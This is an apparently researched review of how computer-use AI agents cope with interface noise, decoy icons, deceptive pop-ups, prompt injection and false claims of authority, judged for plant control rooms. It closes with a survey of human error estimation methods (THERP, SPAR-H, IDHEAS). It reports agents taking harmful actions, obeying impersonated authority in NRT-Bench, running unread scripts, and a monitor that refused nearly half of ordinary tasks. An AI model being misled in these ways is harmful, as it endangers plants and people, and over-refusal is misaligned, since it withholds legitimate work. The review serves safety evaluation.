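Each agent attempted each suitable task three times in its clean version and three times in its noisy one. Five of the seven agents worked on the web and two on the phone. Six ran on GPT-5.5, and the seventh, Anthropic's computer-use agent, ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Both models are far more capable than those in *AgentHijack*. People tried a sample of the noisy tasks first and completed each one within ten steps, which suggests that the noise didn't make the tasks impossible.

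Every agent did worse with noise. On the web, the relative loss in pass@3 ranged from 13.8% to 42.9%. The strongest web agent, Self-Operating Computer, fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, and the weakest of those reported in detail, WebVoyager, fell from 31.3% to 17.9%. Both phone agents scored 40.0% without noise. With noise, Mobile-Agent-E scored 25.7% and AppAgent scored 8.6%, a relative loss of 78.6% for AppAgent. That loss is based on only 35 tasks, of which AppAgent solved 14 without noise and 3 with it.

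Temporal noise caused the largest relative loss, at 35.3%, followed by logical noise (26.7%), behavioural noise (23.1%) and visual noise (16.0%). The effects of individual types of noise varied even more. Blurring the page in grey had almost no effect, whereas an incoming call or a notification at the top of the phone screen reduced successes to zero.

This is worrying for control rooms, where timing matters, though "temporal" here covers much more than slowness. Wu and colleagues think agents often see the current screen correctly but act on an outdated idea of what has already happened. An agent that clicks "open valve", sees no change for a few seconds and clicks again would make the same kind of mistake.

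With visual noise, agents that choose pixel coordinates lost between 6.6% and 12.5%, while those that choose from a set of identified elements lost between 20.0% and 62.5%. This is surprising because an element's name doesn't change when its colour does. Wu and colleagues suggest that the element list can stop matching what is on the screen. They rightly treat the pattern as exploratory, because the agents differ in many other ways. Still, it is a reason not to assume that an element list would protect an agent from a cluttered plant display.

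#### Safety and the path taken

Wu and colleagues also checked whether each run avoided a set of listed unsafe actions and consequences. The Claude agent avoided them in 98.6% of clean runs but only 78.6% of noisy ones, the largest fall among the web agents. Mobile-Agent-E's rate fell from 100% to 80.0%, and AppAgent's from 100% to 54.3%. So noise that leaves the task unchanged can still cause an agent to act unsafely, which a success rate alone wouldn't show.

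It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a plant. Some of the noise is bait, such as a fake search bar or a misleading video thumbnail, and some of the unsafe outcomes are reaching a page with the text "you are hijacked". An ordinary operator interface shouldn't contain either. The measure also counts one unsafe action the same as ten, and a trivial one the same as a disastrous one.

Another measure, the action difference rate, compares the path of a noisy run with that of a clean one. It is the number of steps one would have to replace, delete or insert to turn one path into the other, divided by the length of the clean path. The rate averaged 0.81 even when both runs succeeded. Some of this is probably ordinary variation, because two clean runs by the same agent would differ too. A different path is harmless in a search for a news story, but in a plant the procedure prescribes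 the path, and a detour through other controls could itself be an incident.

#### How far to trust the numbers

The ten-step limit may inflate the losses, especially for temporal noise. Closing a pop-up or waiting for a page uses up steps, so some agents that failed may have been recovering when they reached the limit.

Scoring the best of three attempts has the opposite effect, because a task counts as passed even if two of the three attempts fail. That makes it the wrong statistic for safety. Suppose noise cut an agent's chance of success on each attempt from 80% to 60% on every task. Its pass@3 would fall only from 99.2% to 93.6%, a relative loss of less than 6%.

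The judge is GPT-5.5, the same model that runs six of the seven agents. It agreed with human annotators on 94.4% of task outcomes and 97.2% of safety verdicts, which is good, but those percentages could have come from as few as 36 runs. A judge that favours its own model's work would probably do so in both clean and noisy runs, so the bias should distort the drop in scores between them less than the scores themselves. The direction of the result seems solid, but the exact percentages are much less certain.

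### OSWorld-Noisy: another user at the same computer

*ENVS* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about training agents, uses the mildest perturbations. Its test, OSWorld-Noisy, imitates a second, harmless user who works on the same desktop. Of the 153 small programs that produce the interruptions, 45 imitate unrelated activity by the other user, such as taking notes or browsing folders; 99 produce notifications, update dialogs and similar messages; and nine move, shrink or partly cover the agent's own window.

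Zhou and colleagues allow these programs to type or click only in windows the programs have opened themselves, and don't let them touch the files that decide the score. The agent must also be able to recover within a few actions. They keep 24 of the programs for evaluation. Each of 300 OSWorld tasks gets one interruption, which is the same for every agent, so differences between agents can't come from which interruptions they happened to get.

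All the agents here are versions of UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The scores are pass@8, with up to 15 steps per attempt:

| Version | Clean | With one interruption |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.7% | 20.3% |
| ENVS, trained on clean runs | 30.3% | 28.3% |
| ENVS, trained on interrupted runs | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| ARPO, trained on clean runs | 26.7% | 23.7% |
| ARPO, trained on interrupted runs | 22.3% | 21.7% |

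ENVS first collects successful runs, then trains the model on them, while ARPO, an older method, trains it by trial and error.

The losses are small, with the untrained version dropping from 68 solved tasks to 61, but best-of-eight scoring hides even more failures than best-of-three. Training with interruptions removed the loss for ENVS, but the result was only two tasks better than training without them. No version solved more than 7.5% of the 214 tasks not used in training, so there is very little evidence that robustness carries over to new tasks.

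Training on interrupted runs had another benefit. In a separate test of whether the model refuses requests to click on things that aren't there, the original model scored 14.8%. It scored 1.9% after training on clean successes and 16.7% after training on interrupted ones. All three scores are poor, but the drop suggests that training an agent on recordings of perfect operator runs could make it worse at noticing that a step is impossible, even as it gets better at the procedure.

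*AgentHijack* also tested UI-TARS-1.5-7B, and a pop-up cut its success rate by more than half, compared with about a tenth in OSWorld-Noisy. The scoring differs, but the bigger difference is that an agent can close a window in OSWorld-Noisy and move on, whereas the pop-up in *AgentHijack* is an image that it can't close. A plant therefore can't rely on a single "robustness score" for an agent, and would have to test the agent on the interruptions that the plant's own screens produce.

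### What a control-room version would have to contain

The main standards for managing alarms are ISA-18.2, from the United States, and its international counterpart, IEC 62682. A nuisance alarm sounds too often or unnecessarily, or stays on after the operator has responded correctly. Some chatter, switching on and off within seconds because a reading hovers around its limit. Others go stale and stay on the alarm list for days.

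By the usual definition, an alarm flood begins when ten or more new alarms reach one operator within ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The standards' guideline for normal operation is about one alarm every ten minutes. According to the UK's Health and Safety Executive, two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion there in 1994.

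That is one alarm every 2.4 seconds. If an agent took ten seconds to choose an action, about four new alarms would arrive between its screenshot and its click. If the list puts the newest alarms at the top, the row it meant to acknowledge would have moved down, and it would acknowledge the wrong alarm. A slow agent could make this mistake even if it had understood every alarm correctly.

A useful test would need to include at least the following perturbations and faults. The right-hand column gives a plausible response to each, but the plant's own procedures would have to define the correct one.

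| What happens | What the agent sees | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Chattering alarm | The same alarm returns several times a minute | Check the reading, report the alarm and continue the task |
| Alarm flood | Dozens of alarms, one of which calls for a different procedure | Find that alarm and switch procedures |
| Frozen value | The flow stays at exactly the same figure after the valve moves | Compare it with related readings and don't move the valve again |
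| Bad-quality flag | A normal-looking number with a small mark showing that the sensor is unreliable | Use another sensor, or stop and report |
| Overlapping displays | The control panel for pump B covers the one for pump A | Check the tag before acting |
| Slow response | A command takes 20 seconds to show any effect | Wait, and don't repeat the command |

Some of these are not strictly perturbations, because they can change the correct outcome. A chattering alarm leaves it unchanged, but a bad-quality flag may mean that the agent should no longer finish the task. The test would therefore have to count stopping and calling a person as a success when that is the right thing to do. *GUI-Robust*, by Yang and colleagues, includes such an action, and a control-room test would need one too.

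The biggest change from office tests is that some interruptions in a control room matter. In nearly all the tests above, the pop-up is irrelevant and the best response is to close it. An agent that learned from them to dismiss whatever appears would score well but could be dangerous in a control room. Likewise, an agent that ignored every alarm would get full marks on a test made up only of nuisance alarms.

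Each nuisance alarm therefore needs to be paired with a real alarm that looks identical. In one run, the tank's low-level alarm is false, and three other level readings show that the tank is fine. In the other run, those readings are falling too. The agent has to continue in the first case and respond in the second. Reporting the two error rates separately would show whether an agent that rarely gets distracted can tell false alarms from real ones or is ignoring both.

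The test should also record what the agent does to the alarms. Many systems let an operator "shelve" an alarm, which hides it for a limited time. This is a sensible way to deal with an alarm that keeps switching on and off, but shelving the wrong one removes a warning that the next person on shift may need. Checking only the valves and pumps at the end of the run would not reveal this.

Faults would also need to occur together. OSWorld-Noisy adds one interruption per task, but a single failed transmitter in a plant can freeze a value, trigger a bad-quality flag and set off several alarms at once. The simulated process would have to keep running while the model computes its next action, because pausing it would remove the time pressure of an alarm flood.

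As of early December 2026, no public benchmark appears to test computer-use agents on all these disturbances, or even on nuisance alarms and alarm floods alone. Wu and colleagues compare their work with 15 other benchmarks, all of which use fixed questions, browsers, virtual machines or Android emulators. Newer work such as *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (2026) injects problems while a task is running, but on phones. The tests on industrial and laboratory software described earlier measured whether agents could do the work, without deliberately disturbing them in this way.

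Building such a benchmark looks feasible, because full-scope training simulators already let instructors fail a sensor or start a flood of alarms. Someone would have to connect an agent to the simulator's screens, write the paired scenarios and agree with experienced operators on what counts as a correct response. The last step may well be the slowest, because operators don't always agree on which alarms they can safely ignore.

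## What do misleading displays and messages do to agents?

Misleading content often causes agents to take harmful actions, although the newest models resist some kinds of it much better than models from early 2026 did. The main studies test hostile content, which is text, images or messages that someone has put in front of an agent to make it act wrongly. They don't test broken instruments, which misled the operators in the worst accident at a US commercial nuclear plant.

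### Faults, decoys and false authority

A faulty display misleads by accident, because a sensor has failed or a light doesn't show what people think it shows. The remedy is to compare it with other readings. A decoy is a screen element that invites the wrong click, such as a button that resembles the right one. Comparing readings may not expose a decoy, because they may all be correct, but checking the control's name before clicking helps. A false claim of authority is a message made to look as if it came from a manager, a regulator or a supplier. Readings can't show who sent it, so the agent has to confirm it by a separate route or keep to the procedure.

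These misleading displays and messages all push the agent towards a particular wrong action, unlike the harmless pop-ups and delays discussed earlier. An agent that resists one of them well may still be bad at resisting another.

### The valve light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the feedwater pumps stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed about ten seconds later, but it stuck open. The valve's light on the control panel went out. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving power to open. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, until a newly arrived supervisor had a backup valve closed. About half of the reactor core melted.

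Several readings contradicted the light. The pipe downstream of the valve was hot, the pressure in the cooling system had fallen, and the tank that collected the escaping water was filling. But the operators knew a valve had been leaking before the accident, so they expected a hot pipe. The tank's gauges were out of sight behind the main panel, and more than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes.

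The water level that led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling is a subtler case, because the gauge was accurate. It measured the level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling system. That level was high, but only because steam forming elsewhere was pushing water into the tank. The operators had learned to treat the tank's level as a sign of how much water the whole system held. A second level gauge would have shown the same high level, so they needed a different measurement to find the mistake. Temperature and pressure together, for example, would have shown that the water was boiling.

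### NRT-Bench: false messages to an AI control-room team

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a control-room test of deception. It puts a team of AI operators in charge of a simulated nuclear plant and has another AI model try to mislead them with messages rather than false readings.

One model plays all five roles on the team. A senior reactor operator has the final say, a reactor operator and a turbine operator run the two sides of the plant, a field operator does minor jobs, and a safety adviser reviews the others' decisions. The simulator tracks 14 values, such as pressures and temperatures, and six critical safety functions: control of the chain reaction, removal of heat from the core, a working heat sink, an intact cooling system, an intact containment building and control of radioactivity. Each function is intact, degraded or lost, and the run ends as soon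 as the plant loses one. Tracking these functions measures harm better than most methods do, because no AI judge has to decide whether a piece of text is dangerous.

The attacker can pose as an outside body, an insider or a supplier, or speak through a compromised assistant that the operators consult. It can send up to ten messages in a session and gets a short summary of what each one triggered. It can't change the plant itself, and fixed rules block the most dangerous actions, such as bypassing a safety system, whoever asks for them. The losses must therefore have come from actions within the team's authority or from the team's failure to act.

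#### Two experiments with very different rates

In one experiment, the attacker produced new messages for each of two models, in about 574 sessions per model. In the other, Lee and colleagues replayed the same 149 recorded sessions against four models. The table shows how often the team lost a safety function.

| Model | New attacks | Replayed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 23.7% | 11.4% |
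| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5% | 8.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | not tested | 12.1% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | not tested | 11.4% |

Both models in the first experiment failed much less often in the replay, and Claude went from doing worse than the other model to doing better. The main reason is probably that a live attacker can try another approach when one fails, whereas a recording stays the same however the team answers.

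The choice of recordings probably matters too. Lee and colleagues kept only 217 of 574 original sessions and used 149 of those for the replay. Among other things, they dropped sessions with fewer than three attacker messages. Almost all successful attacks take effect within three messages, so this filter may have removed many of the quickest ones. The replay also leaves out the condition in which the two models differed most. The replay is the fairer comparison between models, but the higher rates are a better guide to what a determined attacker could do.

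Impersonating someone with authority worked best. In the first experiment, it led to the loss of a safety function in 37.8% of sessions with GPT-5.4 mini and 54.2% with Claude. Gradual escalation was nearly as effective against Claude (50.3%), while false urgency worked less often against both.

Of the 149 replayed sessions, 50 caused at least one model to fail and none caused all four to fail. The published counts imply that 37 sessions caused exactly one failure, 11 caused two and 2 caused three. Lee and colleagues call the models' vulnerabilities nearly disjoint, but the small overlap is less striking given the low failure rates. If each model had failed at its own rate, independently of the others, about 55 sessions would have caused at least one failure and probably none would have caused four. Each model also ran only once on each session, so a second run of the same model might have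 failed on different sessions. The result does show that an attack that works on one model often fails on another, which matters for any plan to have models check each other.

The models seemed to have different weak points, though the numbers are small. When the attacker tried to have a pressuriser alarm silenced, Gemma's team lost a safety function in seven of 18 sessions and GPT-5.4 mini's in one. Impersonation succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini in seven of 31 sessions and against Qwen in two.

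#### Safeguards that helped one model and not the other

The first experiment also varied the plant's condition and its defences. Some runs began in normal operation, while in others the cooling system developed a small leak. Lee and colleagues could switch on ten safeguards, including a check on a message's source, a two-person rule for important actions and a requirement to cite a procedure. They could also leave out the safety adviser. Each figure below is the share of roughly 72 sessions in which the plant lost a safety function.

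| Plant condition | Ten safeguards | Adviser | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Off | Off | 26.4% | 38.2% |
| Normal | Off | On | 18.1% | 33.3% |
| Normal | On | Off | 20.8% | 33.3% |
| Normal | On | On | 1.4% | 43.1% |
| Leak | Off | Off | 23.6% | 40.8% |
| Leak | Off | On | 40.3% | 33.3% |
| Leak | On | Off | 29.2% | 44.4% |
| Leak | On | On | 29.2% | 33.3% |

On average, the ten safeguards cut GPT-5.4 mini's rate from 27.1% to 20.2% and raised Claude's from 36.4% to 38.5%. Claude's increase is small enough to be due to chance, so the safe conclusion is that the safeguards didn't help it.

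The gap is largest in normal operation with every defence on, where GPT-5.4 mini's team failed once in 72 sessions and Claude's failed in 43.1%. The adviser accounts for much of this gap. Lee and colleagues found in the logs that Claude, playing the adviser, approved many requests based on false authority that GPT-5.4 mini rejected. They also suggest that some safeguards act only on properly structured requests, and that Claude more often wrote in ordinary prose. That explanation is plausible but untested.

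The adviser didn't consistently help even GPT-5.4 mini. During a leak with the other safeguards off, adding the adviser raised the failure rate from 23.6% to 40.3%. With 72 sessions per condition and a single random seed, differences of ten points could easily be chance, and this one may be partly chance too. Still, the table gives good reason to agree with Lee and colleagues that nobody can certify a safeguard separately from the model it surrounds. A plant that replaced the model would need to test the safeguards again.

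#### What the simulator leaves out

The operators in NRT-Bench exchange text and have no screen, so no model has to find a valve on a diagram or notice that a trend has changed. The models tested are small or mid-sized, although Lee and colleagues call them "frontier", and stronger ones might do better. The experiments cover only normal operation and one type of accident, a leak. The main results include no failure rate for runs without an attack, so some losses during the leak could reflect poor handling of the leak rather than the effect of the attack.

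For a comparison with Three Mile Island, the benchmark's biggest omission is that the attacker can't alter instrument readings. All the plant data the team gets from the simulator is accurate, so the benchmark tests only whether agents believe deceptive people.

### Harmless requests and dangerous screens

Desktop benchmarks include a screen, which NRT-Bench lacks, but no plant. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces OS-BLIND, a set of 300 tasks in which the user's request is harmless and the danger appears only as the agent carries it out. In 159 tasks, the agent encounters something dangerous, such as a fake login page, a scam email or a deceptive pop-up. In the other 141, the agent would cause harm by doing the task, for instance by sending out a document that contains passwords.

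Almost all the open-weight agents took a harmful action on more than 90% of tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so on 73.0% and Claude 4.5 Opus on 48.0%. The two Claude models differed most on pop-ups, which fooled Sonnet on 94% of the tasks that used them and Opus on 44%. Opus sometimes recognized that a pop-up wasn't a genuine browser message.

These rates are higher than the rate of harm per run, because each agent tried each task three times and the task counted as harmful if any of the three runs did harm. An agent with an independent 20% chance of doing harm in each run of every task would score 49%. Some of the tasks, such as those involving harassment or gambling sites, have little to do with running a plant.

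The reasons for the failures carry over better than the rates:

- When the Claude models refused a task, they nearly always did so at the first step. They rarely reconsidered once they had started. In a control room, the sign that something is wrong may well appear halfway through a procedure.
- Splitting a task into small steps hid the danger. On 43 tasks that Sonnet had usually refused, it did harm on 27.9% when given the user's request and on 79.1% when given the same work as a list of steps. A system that passes an agent one step of a procedure at a time could have the same effect.
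- Agents ran installation scripts without reading them if the accompanying instructions looked professional. They had the means to check and didn't use it.

Telling the agent to look out for harm helped only partly. On 50 tasks that Opus had failed in all three runs, this instruction cut Opus's failure rate from 100% to 50% and Sonnet's from 98% to 84%. A separate monitoring system, MirrorGuard, cut one small agent's rate from 100% to 24%, but refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks. A control-room agent that refused nearly half its legitimate work would be of little use, and refusing to act during a loss of feedwater could itself cause harm.

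*RiOSWorld*, an earlier benchmark by Yang, Shao and colleagues, found similar problems in ten older models, from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of its 492 tasks, 254 had a danger in the environment and 238 had one in the user's request. Agents showed an intention to take the risky action in 84.9% of cases and completed it in 59.6%. The 50 tasks most relevant to a control room put misleading text on the screen, including supposed warnings and notifications. Agents tended to trust this text without checking it, and completed the harmful action in 88.9% of these cases.

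The RiOSWorld rates are probably higher than agents would produce in ordinary use, because Yang and colleagues mostly selected tasks that had often triggered the risk in trials and made some of the risks easier to trigger. Some of the pop-up failures were also due to poor aim, as agents often tried to close the box but clicked on its contents instead. An operator would call that a slip rather than a deception, but the effect on the equipment would be the same.

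### Decoys that draw the click

*Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested decoys on their own. The researchers took 885 screenshots on which two specialised agents had clicked correctly and added ordinary icons from other software, without covering the correct target. The icons contained nothing harmful, so a filter for malicious text would let them through. An AI model chose icons and positions that were likely to confuse an agent, in up to five rounds of three attempts.

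Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most robust of the nine models in the main results. It missed the target on 22.2% of the screens it had originally got right, compared with about 3.2% when the icons were random. It clicked the decoy on about 15% of screens. The small agents UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GUI-Owl-7B missed the target on 33.0% and 51.7% of the screens they had originally got right.

In the 22.2% figure, a screen counts as a failure if any attempt within the whole budget worked; after the first round of three, the figure was 7.0%. Each test was a single click on a still image, so the agent had no chance to recover. An agent can undo a wrong click in most office software, but not a click on a button that acts immediately.

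Icons designed to mislead one small agent also misled Claude 22.2% of the time, and those designed against a second small agent did so 21.9% of the time. This suggests that the models share some weakness in telling similar elements apart, whereas the failures in NRT-Bench were mostly separate. The same screens may not fool every model.

Plant displays contain unintended decoys, such as rows of identical pump symbols or the near-identical tags in the inspection round. The experiment didn't include such displays, but well-chosen icons harmed Claude's performance much more than random ones, which had little effect. A similar symbol next to the right one may therefore be a greater hazard than general clutter.

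Defences against decoys can create their own problems. In *LaSM*, Yan, Gui and colleagues (2025) adjusted part of a small open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, so that it paid more attention to the relevant parts of the screen. The adjusted model closed 74.8% of pop-ups whose text was unrelated to the request and 61.1% of those whose text matched it. Without the change, the model closed about a fifth to a quarter of small pop-ups with unrelated text. But the test counted closing the pop-up as the only correct response so, like the pop-up tests described earlier, it rewards an agent for dismissing whatever appears.

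### Results from newer frontier models

Most of the models above are small or about a year old. For newer models, the best evidence comes from developers' own tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate was 57.1% by the 200th attempt. In a restricted coding environment, the same kind of attack never succeeded in 200 attempts.

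By July, attack success rates were much lower. According to The Decoder, attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. This looks like real progress, since the Gray Swan figures compare two models on the same test. But the browser result can't be compared directly with the February figures, because the surface and the number of attempts differ, and it comes from a browser rather than a control system.

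Injection tests aren't enough for a plant, because a model can get better at ignoring planted instructions while becoming more willing to believe someone who claims to be in charge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark, but that it accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5. NRT-Bench's most successful attacks used claims of authority.

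TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for OpenAI's models when an attack comes directly through the chat, but higher ones when it comes through tools and outside content. The indirect route is the more likely one in a plant, where an agent might read work orders, supplier notices and shift logs. Keeping the control network off the internet wouldn't protect the agent from a false document that an employee loaded in good faith.

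Both companies have since released newer models. A plant would want figures for the exact model it planned to use, measured while the model works through a screen and faces repeated attempts to mislead it.

### Checking one reading against another

Cross-checking means comparing a reading with others that should change along with it. An agent at Three Mile Island might have done this more persistently than the operators. After the command to close the valve, it could have checked the pipe temperature, system pressure and collecting tank every few seconds without tiring. It could have done so only if those values were on screens it could open and its instructions or training led it to look.

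The readings also have to fail independently, so two displays fed by the same sensor count as one reading. If each of two sensors is wrong one time in 1,000 and their faults are independent, both are wrong at once one time in a million. If one fault in ten has a cause that affects both sensors, both are wrong at once about one time in 10,000, or roughly 100 times as often. As the pressuriser showed, even two working gauges can support the same mistake if they measure the same thing.

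Cross-checking is less effective against messages that falsely claim authority. A request to reduce flow could be consistent with every reading on the screen and still be a bad idea. Cross-checking helps more when a message makes a claim about the plant, such as that a sensor is faulty. The most dangerous message may be one that gives the agent a reason to ignore the reading that contradicts it. Nobody sent such a message at Three Mile Island, but the known leak gave operators a similar reason to dismiss a contradictory reading.

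None of the four benchmarks above gives an agent a false instrument reading, so they don't show whether agents would cross-check one. OS-BLIND provides some indirect evidence. In it, Claude 4.5 Opus sometimes opened and read a suspicious email attachment before running it, but didn't do the same for scripts inside a tidy, professional-looking project. Ding and colleagues say the decision to inspect depended on how trustworthy the surroundings looked. A control-room display looks trustworthy, so an agent might not check it unless the procedure required a second reading.

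NRT-Bench could probably test this with a modest change. The simulator would keep the true value of a reading but show the team a false one, and the safety functions would still show whether harm followed. Some runs would need a false valve light contradicted by several correct readings. Others would need a correct light and one broken temperature sensor, so that an agent couldn't pass by distrusting every valve light. In a third set, several displays could repeat the error of one failed sensor, so that an agent that always sided with the majority would fail.

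## How often do trained human operators make errors?

By standard methods, a trained operator's estimated chance of error on a simple, practised action is between about one in 1,000 and one in 100. A misleading display or too little time can raise it above one in two. These estimates are less reliable than they look because many began as expert judgments. The low ones are also hard to check because professionals rarely make errors in simple simulator tasks.

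Figures for operator error come from human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to fail at particular tasks. Nuclear plants use it in probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the probabilities of many failures into the probability of an accident. Those failures include both human errors, such as operators failing to restore feedwater, and equipment faults, such as a backup pump failing to start.

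### Types of error, and what to divide by

A slip is a correct intention carried out wrongly, such as clicking on valve B when you meant valve A. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as skipping a check after a phone call. A mistake is a wrong plan carried out as intended, as when the operators at Three Mile Island deliberately cut back the emergency cooling. Operators often notice a slip when they look again, but a mistake is harder for them to notice because they still believe the plan is right.

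Analysts also separate errors of omission (not doing something required) from errors of commission (doing something wrong or uncalled for). Omissions are easier to study because the procedure lists every required action, while the possible wrong actions are almost endless. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF)*, a 2023 research report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues still count errors of commission among the main gaps in the data.

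The human error probability is the number of errors on a task divided by the number of opportunities for that error. Suppose an operator misreads one value in every 100 inspection rounds of 29 readings each. The error probability is one in 100 per round but one in 2,900 per reading. Both figures are correct, so comparing error probabilities means little unless they use the same definition of an opportunity.

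An error rate per opportunity is also different from a share of failures. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cites estimates that human error contributes up to 50% of system failures at full power and up to 70% during shutdowns. These shares depend on how often equipment fails, so they don't measure how often operators make errors. If a plant has ten failures a year, five of them human, and engineers eliminate four of the equipment failures, the human share rises from 50% to 83% even though operators perform no worse.

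### THERP: look up each step, then combine

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) is the oldest method still in wide use. Swain and Guttmann (1980) published it as a draft for the NRC in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, and the final version followed in 1983. Bell and Swain (1983) wrote a companion guide to the procedure.

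An analyst first talks the task through with operators and breaks it into steps. The analyst then draws a tree that branches into success and failure at each step, and looks up the probability of each error in the handbook's tables. These probabilities are adjusted for conditions such as stress, and for whether an earlier error makes a later one more likely. To get the probability that the whole task fails, the analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds up the results for the paths that end in failure. Finally, the analyst allows for the chance that someone notices the error in time.

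Hanover College's *PSY 330 Human Factors* (2000), a set of lecture slides, reproduces three values from Swain and Guttmann:

- 0.003 for selecting the wrong control from a group of identical, labelled ones
- 0.01 for failing to recognise that an item in front of the operator has the wrong status
- 0.5 for turning a control the wrong way under stress, when its design goes against what people expect

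The last is about 170 times the first, so a bad control can affect the error rate far more than an operator's care does. The handbook also puts the probability of reading the wrong display at 0.003 when similar displays differ only in their labels. At that rate, if errors are independent, an operator would read at least one wrong display in about 8% of 29-check inspection rounds. That seems plausible for tags that differ only in a final A, B or C, though nobody has measured it for this round.

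### SPAR-H: one starting value and eight adjustments

THERP takes a lot of work, so the NRC developed a simpler method, SPAR-H, for its own plant risk models and published it in 2005. SPAR-H starts with a nominal error probability of 0.001 for an action or 0.01 for a diagnosis. The analyst then rates eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier, which is 1 for an ordinary rating.

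Take opening the feedwater valve during a loss of feedwater. High stress doubles the error probability, and moderate complexity doubles it again:

0.001 × 2 × 2 = 0.004

That is one error in 250 opportunities. But it covers only operating the valve, and the operator must first work out what is wrong. With the same two multipliers, this diagnosis has an error probability of 0.01 × 2 × 2 = 0.04. SPAR-H adds the two probabilities, for a total of 0.044. Diagnosis therefore accounts for over 90% of the estimated error probability.

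A misleading display changes the result completely. SPAR-H gives missing or misleading indications a multiplier of 50, so the combined multiplier for the diagnosis becomes 200. Simple multiplication would give a probability of 2, which is impossible. When three or more factors make things worse, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction, where N is the nominal value and M the combined multiplier:

error probability = N × M / (N × (M − 1) + 1)

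Here the result is 2 / 2.99, or about 0.67. By this estimate, about two in three attempts at the diagnosis would fail, so the misreading at Three Mile Island looks much less like unusual incompetence.

The NRC's guide to applying SPAR-H also adds an allowance for dependence on earlier errors and a minimum value. The minimum stops analysts from multiplying several favourable ratings into an implausibly small error probability. It doesn't solve the larger problem that the multipliers come mostly from THERP, whose data are of unclear origin.

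### What IDHEAS changes

The NRC's newer method is the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS). The NRC published IDHEAS-ECA, the version for assessing plant events and conditions, in 2022. Analysts use it to identify which mental function could fail: detecting information, understanding it, deciding, acting or coordinating between teams. The method has 20 influencing factors instead of eight, and its probabilities come from a database that combines simulator results, operating records, laboratory experiments and expert judgment.

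It also combines the factors differently. Three of them (how familiar the scenario is, how good the information is and how complex the task is) set a base probability, and the others modify it, mostly by adding their effects together. If two modifiers would each double the error probability on their own, together they triple it, whereas in SPAR-H they quadruple it. The NRC commissioned a review of the evidence for this approach, including interviews with people who had developed other methods.

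For a control room, the most useful change may be that IDHEAS calculates the chance of running out of time separately. If Pc is the probability of a cognitive failure and Pt the probability of being too late, then

overall error probability = 1 − (1 − Pc) × (1 − Pt)

Pt, the probability that a crew fails because it runs out of time, depends on how much crews differ in speed. *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* (Chang, 2024) reviews response times from two sets of simulator studies. A lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow crews, generally fitted these times best. For short tasks, a crew at the 95th percentile could take six times as long as the median crew. For long tasks, Chang suggests twice the median time as a reasonable bound.

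Suppose the median crew restores feedwater in five minutes and has 20 minutes to do it. If the 95th-percentile crew takes six times as long as the median, about 10% of crews will be too late. If it takes twice as long, about one crew in 2,000 will be too late. With a Pc of 0.04, the overall error probability is about 14% in the first case and just over 4% in the second. Crews can fail by being too slow even if they make no wrong decisions, and we can't tell how often from the average response time alone.

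The sixfold figure probably overstates the spread somewhat, because some of the slow crews had made an error, such as opening the wrong procedure, and then corrected it. IDHEAS is supposed to count such errors under Pc.

NRC analysts who tried the method couldn't always tell which level of a factor applied, and the agency is writing a more detailed guide. Hunter, Pan and colleagues describe the NRC as exploring a switch from SPAR-H to IDHEAS-ECA in its assessments of plant events. They also note that the existing error probabilities in the NRC's plant models are industry averages, which may not describe any particular plant's crew.

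### When one person checks another

When one operator checks another's work, their errors are rarely independent, because the checker looks at the same screen, has the same training, and often expects a trusted colleague to be right.

THERP has five levels of dependence. In the table, N is the checker's error probability when working independently, and the last two columns assume N is 0.01 for both people.

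| Dependence | Checker's error probability after a first error | With N = 0.01 | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 15% | 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 50.5% | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

With high dependence, even a very good checker misses about half of the errors. Training the checker until N is practically zero would only lower the miss rate from 50.5% to 50%. Making the check less dependent would help much more, for example by having the checker read a different instrument before seeing the first person's answer.

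These formulas are weighted averages of N and 1, where 1 has a weight of 0%, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the handbook documents no basis for those weights and recommends revising them once data are available. Analysts have used the weights unchanged for more than four decades.

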